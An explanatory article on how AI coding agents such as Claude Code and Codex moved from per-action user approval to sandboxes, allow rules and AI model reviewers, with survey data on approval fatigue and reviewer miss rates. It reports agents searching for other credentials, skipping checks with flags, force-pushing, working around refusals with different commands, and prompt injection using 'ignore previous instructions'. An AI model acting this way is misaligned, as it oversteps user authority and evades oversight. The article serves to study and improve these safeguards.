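# From User Approval to Autonomous Action in AI Coding Agents, 2024–2026

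## How coding agents act and where approval can sit

A *coding agent* is an AI model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, having other software carry it out, and reading the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, and editors such as Cursor and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) have built-in agents. Agents change files and run programs on a working machine and send data to other computers, so someone or something must decide whether each action may go ahead. At first, the user usually approved or rejected actions one at a time. Since 2024, the makers of these tools have shifted much of this decision-making to preset limits and to second AI models.

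In early 2024, the question of where to require approval hardly came up, because most AI help with programming was either code completion or chat. Code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot suggested a line or block in the editor, which entered the file only if the programmer accepted it. Chat assistants answered with code that the programmer copied across and ran. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, puts both at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, because the person always decides whether to act on a suggestion. The first tools that edited files and ran commands themselves came next, and many of them still asked the user before doing anything consequential, which is Osmani's level 1.

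### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. Software called the harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a *tool call*, which is a request for one action, such as editing a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The harness performs the action, appends the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

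The model never touches the machine directly. It produces text, and a program called the harness acts on that text. Every kind of approval before an action depends on this separation, because the harness can hold a request, refuse it or send it to somebody else for a decision. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, and that an instruction to the model changes only what the model attempts.

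Suppose a user working on a JavaScript project types "fix the failing test and push the change". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* walks through nearly the same request. The agent's steps differ considerably in what they put at risk and whether anyone can undo them.

1. The agent reads files: the error output, the test, the source code. Nothing on disk changes. But the text is now in front of the model, including any passwords in it and any instructions that a stranger has planted there.
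2. It edits a source file. This is the easiest step to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent's editing tool changes it, and the user can go back to an earlier state.
3. It runs the tests. Tests are programs, and they can do whatever the user's account can do. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's undo feature does not track files that shell commands change. Git, the version-control system most projects use, can restore files it already tracks, though not a database that a test has emptied.
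4. The tests need a library that the machine lacks, so the agent installs a package. That downloads other people's code, and some packages run a script of their own during installation. Removing the package afterwards does not reverse what the script did.
5. It pushes, which means sending the saved changes to the project's shared copy on a server. A later change can cancel the code. It cannot recall copies that colleagues or automated systems have already fetched, or a password that went out with them. A force push goes further and overwrites the shared history.

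### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and illustrates some of them with examples from the company's internal incident log.

An *overeager action* is a step the agent takes to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one logged case, an agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with a flag that skips the check. Similarly, an agent asked to push a fix might force the push after the server rejects it. Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to catch because the agent's reasoning is ordinary problem-solving that goes further than the user wanted, with no hostile intent to detect.

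An honest mistake is a misjudgement of how far an action reaches. For example, an agent might assume that a shared branch is its own and delete a colleague's work. Honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart from overeagerness. In one case that could count as either, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it.

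*Prompt injection* refers to instructions hidden in material the agent reads and intended to divert it from the user's task. The harness appends tool output to the same text that holds the user's request, so the model can receive a sentence from a package's documentation in the same way it receives the request. In the example task, such instructions would likely enter during the reading and installing steps.

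The last possibility is that the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it tests each new model for this but did not currently see it in practice. At the time, the company's model reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later made Sonnet 5 the default for that job. The remark is a developer's observation of its own earlier models, so it doesn't establish whether later ones pursue their own goals.

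### Before, during and after the work

Most tools let the user choose a combination of several kinds of approval through a *permission mode*, a setting that determines which tool calls run without asking and who or what decides on the rest. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code, from one in which only reads run without asking to one in which everything does. The table shows how four kinds of approval apply to the example task. The sandbox column describes Codex's defaults, based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the other columns describe Claude Code.

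| Step | Prompt (Manual mode) | Standing rule | Sandbox (Codex) | Model reviewer (auto mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Does not ask | A deny rule can close off a file that holds passwords | Allows reading | Skips it |
| Edit source | Asks | A rule can cover one folder | Allows writing in the project folder | Skips most edits inside the project |
| Run tests | Asks | `Bash(npm test)` allows this command every time | Confines the test's writes and cuts off the network | Checks the command unless a narrow rule allows it |
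| Install a package | Asks | A rule can allow the install command | Network is off, so Codex has to ask | Allows packages the project already declares |
| Push | Asks | A deny rule for `git push` blocks it in every mode | Network is off and Git's own folder is read-only, so Codex has to ask | Allows an ordinary push, blocks a force push |

A *permission prompt* is a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse one tool call before it runs. It can stop harm from any of the four sources, because the action has not happened yet and the user knows what they wanted. But the command shown in the dialog may not reveal its consequences. For example, `npm test` looks the same whether or not the test code deletes something. The user also has to be paying attention. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when people must answer many permission prompts, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for adding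 a sandbox to Claude Code. Prompts can cover results as well as actions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes some VS Code sessions in which the user first approves contacting a web address and then separately approves adding the fetched text to the conversation, as a defence against prompt injection.

Users can also give approval earlier, when the agent proposes a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and explores but normally cannot edit source files until the user accepts its proposal. Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch a wrong direction, such as deleting the failing test, but a poor way to catch a bad command, because a plan that ends in "push the change" leaves out what the agent will do if the push fails. Accepting the plan also switches the session to another permission mode, which governs the agent's individual actions from then on.

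To avoid answering the same prompt repeatedly, users can write an *allow rule*, a standing instruction that lets every tool call matching a pattern run without a prompt. Deny rules block matching calls, and ask rules force a prompt. These rules are predictable, but they match text literally. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule meant to limit the download command `curl` to one website misses the same request if it has an extra space or the address is stored in a variable. A pattern can also be too broad. `devbox run *`, written to approve work inside a development environment, also approves `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Even the narrow rule for `npm test` approves whatever the project's test script contains, and the agent may have just edited that script. Microsoft describes VS Code's rules for terminal commands as a convenience and "not a security boundary".

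A *sandbox* is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system or a container (an isolated environment for running programs), on the files and network an agent's commands can reach. The limits apply regardless of a command's purpose, so if a test script tries to write to the user's home folder, the operating system blocks the write whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that the limits extend to every process a command starts, which text-matching rules cannot do.

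A sandbox doesn't restrict what an agent does within its limits, though. Anthropic notes that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still damage the project. A sandbox that permits connections to the project's server will also allow a push whether or not the user would have approved it. Bolin says that Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, which runs commands. Tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services, have to supply their own safeguards.

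That takes judgement, which a *model reviewer* supplies in the user's place. It is a separate AI model that allows or blocks tool calls, and vendors call it a classifier, Auto-review or an LLM judge. Unlike a fixed rule, it can weigh an action against what the user asked for. Under Anthropic's published defaults, the reviewer lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, but this exception doesn't cover packages the agent chose itself. The reviewer also blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved.

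A reviewer, whether human or model, will also sometimes be wrong. The *miss rate* (false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two dangerous actions run, and the reviewer interrupts the work by blocking about ten harmless ones. The percentages are easy to misread side by side because the 20% applies to 10 dangerous actions and the 1% to 990 harmless ones. A stricter reviewer would usually let fewer dangerous actions through but block more harmless ones.

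Approval after the work takes the form of a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before someone merges it into the project. The person reviewing sees the finished change with its test results and can reject all of it, which protects the project's code. But this review comes too late to stop anything the agent did along the way, such as sending a password to a stranger or running a package's install script, and much of that leaves no trace in the proposed change. Not every task goes through a pull request, either. The example user asked for a push, and Claude Code's reviewer by default permits an ordinary push straight to a project's main branch, unless the server's own protections prevent it.

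### Watching, and handing the decision over

Osmani puts users who must approve each action at a different level from users who watch and can interrupt. At level 1, the agent waits for an answer. At level 2, the user hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, mostly uninvolved. If the user goes to lunch, a level 1 agent stops at the next prompt, while a level 2 agent carries on and pushes its changes. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the tool call in progress, which helps with a long test run but hardly at all with a push that takes a second. Watching works best on steps that are slow or reversible. Osmani's questions about autonomy include how quickly people will know that something has gone wrong and how cleanly they can undo it.

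Taking the user out of a decision can likewise mean removing the approval or giving it to a different approver, and Codex has a separate setting for each. With the approval policy at `never`, nobody answers requests, so Codex does what it can within the sandbox and any action that needs more access fails. With the reviewer set to `auto_review`, the sandbox stays the same and eligible requests still arise, but a second model answers them. In VS Code's in-between arrangement, a model assesses each tool call and passes those it does not approve to the user.

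*Bypass mode*, often called YOLO mode, is the permission mode that removes the most approval, since tool calls run without a prompt or a model reviewer. Whether it also turns off the sandbox depends on the tool. Codex's `--yolo` option turns off both approvals and the sandbox. VS Code's "Allow all" level removes only the prompts, so if the user has turned on the sandbox, it still restricts terminal commands.

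## How users treated permission prompts

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it and refuse when something is wrong. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before each edit or command. According to figures published by Anthropic, users approved nearly every request, and more experienced users more often turned the requests off, though it is harder to establish whether users had stopped paying attention.

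### More experience, fewer prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably join the API calls into sessions, so its figures on auto-approval and interruptions come from Claude Code alone.

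Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also stopped Claude more often while it was working, interrupting about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were also building trust and attempting bigger tasks. The longest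 turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the number of users doubling by mid-February and to people returning from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

The link between experience and auto-approval has a selection problem. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from casual users from the start, so the gap between 20% and 40% may partly reflect who stayed rather than how users changed. Anthropic also notes that every new user starts with prompts switched on, so some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along. The data also come from one company's product over a few months.

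### Prompts approved and prompts switched off

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or users behind its figure, so the difference could reflect either different samples or a change in user behaviour. The August post also announced that a model reviewer would replace most prompts by default, so Anthropic had a reason to present prompts as ineffective.

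Users were much harder on plans. When Claude proposed a plan for approval, they rejected 39% of them.

Many users also arranged for commands to run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule by hand for Bash, the shell through which Claude Code runs commands. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. These are very different decisions, since "don't ask again" may cover only one harmless command, while bypass mode covers everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

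Some of the handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users, in which case nearly half had a rule that approves practically anything, or only of those with handwritten rules, in which case about a quarter of all active users did.

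OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`, but gives no number. It also reports a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex run in bypass mode.

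A rule for `python` allows almost anything because Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever code it receives. The command `python report.py` runs a file that the agent may have written a minute earlier, and `python -c` runs code typed directly into the command. That code can delete a folder, send a password file to a website or run another command, such as a force push. The rule checks only how the command begins, so all of these run without a prompt. In Codex, such a rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. A developer who wrote the rule after approving dozens of harmless scripts may have been thinking only of scripts like those.

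These rules are better evidence of lost control than the approval rate, since they authorise commands that nobody has seen yet. They still don't prove carelessness, because someone working in a disposable container with nothing valuable inside could sensibly allow everything. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bypass sessions ran in such containers.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic infers from the 97% figure that many users click through reflexively. It words this cautiously and accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if most prompts are safe, a careful user will approve most of them too. Suppose that two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

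| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | 9 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 990) | 21 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 100% |

The attentive user also turns down some harmless requests, perhaps because another approach would be better. Both users have the same approval rate, even though the attentive user catches nearly every dangerous request and the other catches none. A 97% approval rate would only prove that users let dangerous actions through if more than 3% of requests were dangerous, because dangerous requests would then outnumber refusals.

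The true share is probably lower than that. Model reviewers don't get tired, and they approve an even higher share of requests than people do. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives in internal use. Anthropic found that its own reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Both reviewers miss some dangers, and they judged a different mix of actions from the one behind the 97%. Even so, their figures show that a reviewer can check every request and still approve nearly all of them.

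Users rejected plans more often than commands, which shows that they don't accept everything put in front of them. But the difference doesn't by itself show that they read plans more carefully, because they would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan contains many decisions, any of which may be wrong, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

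The approval rate also covers only the prompts that appeared. Users in bypass mode see none, and users with broad rules see fewer. The rate may therefore leave out the users most tired of prompts, which would make the remaining users look more attentive than users in general. It may also leave out many routine commands, in which case the requests that users did judge would be riskier than average.

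To show that users are inattentive, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous and count refusals of dangerous and harmless requests separately. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did this with people who don't work in software. In one part of the study, 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant during a day of email, travel and errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. Participants approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they clearly distinguished between the two but still allowed many overreaching actions.

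If only 1 request in 100 had been overreaching, the same two rates would have produced an overall approval rate of about 94%, close to Anthropic's figure for March, and that average would have hidden the 40%. Yan's numbers don't apply directly to developers, though, because the whole session took about 11 minutes, nothing real was at stake, and some of the overreach was mild. An unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight was approved by 88% of participants, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

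Testing for fatigue also requires measuring whether the same people refuse fewer dangerous requests as prompts accumulate. Anthropic has since run an experiment on developers' prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

Even a measured miss rate doesn't explain why people approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 80 of them partly to automatic approval and 31 partly to prompts that gave the user too little information. One prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show what the script will do. The reports can't show how often such approvals lead to damage, because they include only cases where something went wrong.

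### What developers say about their own habits

Two independent studies from 2026 asked developers how they handled permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a series of similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

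The same respondents said their attention varied with the risk. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If their behavior matches these reports, an approval rate averaged over all prompts doesn't show the care they take with the few that matter. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from those approvals would automate decisions the user had never really made.

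In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share giving those answers was highest for access to the internet, external services and connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

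Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who weren't (70% versus 43%), and this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of code changes, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review, including destructive commands.

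Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. Salerno and colleagues suspect that their respondents understated how careless they had become. Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their submissions, mostly because they were completed too quickly. They didn't ask about allow rules. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

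Researchers were studying habituation, in which people stop noticing repeated warnings, well before coding agents existed. A 2015 brain-scan study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that repeatedly changing a warning's appearance reduces the effect. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had a limited understanding of them. These findings make approval fatigue plausible, but they don't show how strong it is with coding agents, whose prompts concern a task the user has just set and may be watching.

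### Approving less and watching more

Anthropic instead interpreted its February data as showing that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. The main evidence for this interpretation is that auto-approval and interruptions rise together. The surveys offer some support. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

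Six months later, Anthropic described users as clicking by reflex. The accounts can both be true, since one concerns people who had turned prompts off and the other concerns people who still received them. Both also support the direction Anthropic was taking its product.

The interruption figures are weak evidence that users monitored agents closely. Even experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that they "don't intervene much more often" than newcomers. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Its published curves also average all users at each experience level, so they don't show whether the users who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

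Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work right. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user checking the work may also notice a danger, but the data don't show how often.

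An interruption count also depends on how often the agent needs correcting. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users were granting more autonomy and getting better results. That is reasonable, but it means the count can be low under good supervision or high because the agent is struggling, so it can't by itself measure how closely users are watching.

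Users can stop monitoring agents closely, just as they can stop reading prompts. About 40% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42% sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said it was impossible to tell what subagents (helper agents started by a main agent) were doing. Older research on automation found that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with something else. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that operators of a more reliable system get less practice at catching its failures.

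To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would need to follow the same users over time on tasks of similar difficulty and see whether those who stop approving each action notice dangerous ones in time to stop them. Wu and colleagues leave both explanations as hypotheses for future work. Developers may read prompts less closely when they are watching the agent, and they may also read less closely as prompts accumulate.

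## Claude Code: from a prompt for each action to auto mode by default

When Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, users mostly chose between two extremes. By default, it asked before each file edit or shell command. With the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, it ran in bypass mode and asked about almost nothing. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison told a room of Claude Code enthusiasts that they should always use the flag, which got a cheer, and also that they should never use it. He was getting "enormous value" from agents with few restrictions but worried about what they might do.

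Later in 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox that let commands run within fixed limits without a prompt. Anthropic considers the sandbox safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. In 2026 it added auto mode, in which a model reviewer replaces most prompts. Anthropic first aimed it at people who would otherwise have used bypass mode.

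### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve it first, and it worked only with newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In early June, Anthropic (2026) let customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry opt in. General availability followed on 10 July, and Ishikawa's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) lists auto mode's opening on those three cloud services among that day's main changes.

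On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra tokens the reviewer uses. Enterprise customers, and those who pay through the API or a cloud service, still had to opt in, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month.

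It took closer to seven weeks. Anthropic's changelog shows that on 19 September the company moved reviews for Enterprise and API customers to its own servers by default, which removed the extra charge for them too. Interactive sessions on third-party cloud services started in auto mode from 25 September, and terminal and VS Code sessions did so on every plan and provider from 28 September. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

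Developers can also run Claude Code from a script or another program, often with nobody present to answer a prompt. On 29 September, Anthropic made some of these runs start in auto mode as well, but it reversed the change on 16 October. If the developer has not chosen a mode, these runs now start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any tool call that needs approval unless a rule or a program approves it.

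On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. The email presumably concerns the other apps, since Enterprise sessions in Claude Code had already been starting in auto mode for over three weeks. Anthropic says its findings from Claude Code helped it strengthen auto mode across its products, but the safety data it published with the August announcement cover only Claude Code.

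### One command through the system

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a Git project, and they can exist on the user's machine, the shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete those. Auto mode should block that command.

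Claude Code first checks each command against the user's rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and a narrow allow rule lets it run without review. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those for any shell command or for Python, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Otherwise, the commands most capable of causing damage would run without review. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

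Some tool calls then skip the reviewer because they can do little lasting harm. These include reading and searching files, as well as editing files inside the project, since the user can inspect those edits through version control. Edits to Git's own folder, shell start-up files and most of Claude Code's settings still go to the reviewer because these files are sensitive, and the first read outside the project brings up a prompt. Narrow rules such as the one for `npm test` stay active, so a test that the agent has just rewritten can still run without review.

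No exemption covers the branch deletion, so it goes to the reviewer. The reviewer's instructions have a fixed part and three parts that customers can change: which infrastructure to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to make. They require the reviewer to consider what a command would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script's contents. The reviewer treats several commands joined together as one action.

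In March, more than 20 default rules blocked actions that would destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. The reviewer checks an action against these rules, then looks for an exception, and then considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. In the branch clean-up example, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only local branches.

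Anthropic has since loosened some rules and tightened others. The March rules blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed such a push as allowed by default if its contents broke no other rule. It also listed many more specific actions as blocked, such as disabling a test that guards a security feature, deleting shared temporary files by wildcard, or starting another agent with neither a sandbox nor human approval.

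The reviewer decides in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, it rereads the same input and reasons through the case before making the final decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so Anthropic spends computing power on reasoning only for the suspicious ones. The second stage can't block a call that the first stage allowed, because it reviews only flagged calls.

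Before the agent reads the result of each tool call, such as a web page, a file or a command's output, a separate scan on Anthropic's servers checks it for attempts to take control of the agent. If a page contains "ignore previous instructions" followed by a command that downloads and runs a script, the scan adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent still receives the suspicious text. A prompt injection can therefore cause harm only if it redirects the agent despite any warning and the reviewer accepts the resulting tool call.

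An agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested would look fully authorised to the reviewer. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote, and can block it. It then reviews the subagent's individual actions by the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its work as a whole, in case something the subagent read redirected it. If so, the reviewer can only attach a warning to the subagent's report, which the main agent still receives.

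### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code removes the agent's text and the results of tool calls before it sends the conversation for review. In the branch example, the reviewer would see the user's request and the delete command, but not the agent's explanation of why those branches could be deleted or the list of branches the server returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was definitely its own, and the reviewer might believe it. Anthropic also removes tool results to keep hostile instructions, which usually arrive in them, away from the reviewer. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". Even without seeing the file, the reviewer has enough reason to block the call, because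 the agent is trying to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different amounts of the conversation. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions when given the full conversation, possibly because the transcript was longer and the agent's own account influenced the decision. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

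The main drawback is that the reviewer often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it. It also cannot check whether the branches selected for deletion are old, and would miss a harmful purpose that appeared only in the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic regards monitoring of that reasoning as a separate, complementary safeguard.

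Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context through Claude Code itself, without relying on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now shows the reviewer whether the project contains any. For a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The reviewer also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This file can come with a downloaded project, so the reviewer may read text the user has never seen.

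### After a block

A blocked agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. In the March design, it also received an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In the branch example, the agent might ask the user which branches to delete. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since the agent usually loses one attempt and carries on.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Anthropic described these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want. In March, unattended runs ended when they reached a limit. According to Anthropic's November documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the run continue. This is more convenient for long jobs, but it gives an unattended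 agent more chances to find an action that the reviewer will accept.

An agent can also obey a refusal literally but reach the same result with a different command. One release of Claude Code included a message telling the agent that a refusal covered the outcome as well as the exact command. Anthropic withdrew that message on 7 October without giving a reason in its changelog.

Users can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they have to be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch. The permission normally covers one action. Users can also add blocks by saying, for example, "don't push", even if the default rules would allow the push. However, the reviewer looks for such instructions in the conversation each time, and they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises anyone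 who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule.

By August, Anthropic had added hard denies, which block an action even if the user has permitted it. The main one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A hard deny prevents the reviewer from wrongly treating an earlier remark as permission, but the reviewer still has to identify that the command would leak data.

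Organisations can add their own hard denies, which give them more control than ordinary block rules because a developer's own exception can override a block rule. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to use the permission system's deny rules for anything that must never run, since Claude Code applies those before it consults the reviewer.

### The March evaluation

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, which Anthropic generated for the test.

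| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the number of blocked calls in the first set from about 850 to about 40, but the reviewer then missed two to three times as many overeager actions and about three times as many data leaks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would mistakenly block one in every 250 harmless calls on average, so an agent could work through long tasks with few interruptions.

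Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It means the reviewer missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise. If the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic chose and used the cases. The set couldn't include overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder or easier for the reviewer to catch. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what information the reviewer receives, so the reviewer may do worse on new cases. The synthetic leaks give a more precise miss rate, about 57 in 1,000, but Anthropic wrote those attacks.

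In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified that a command would force-push or delete something, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), which does not mention force-pushing. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as general approval.

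The branch case shows how easily this can happen. The user asked for a clean-up of branches, and deleting branches is one way to do that, so a reviewer that looks for any sign of consent will find one. To block the command, the reviewer has to detect that the user never said which branches to delete or whether to delete them from the shared server, where colleagues may still need them.

Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. People often give instructions in shorthand and expect the agent to fill in the details. A reviewer that required explicit permission for every detail would block a lot of work that users wanted, as the version that received only tool calls did.

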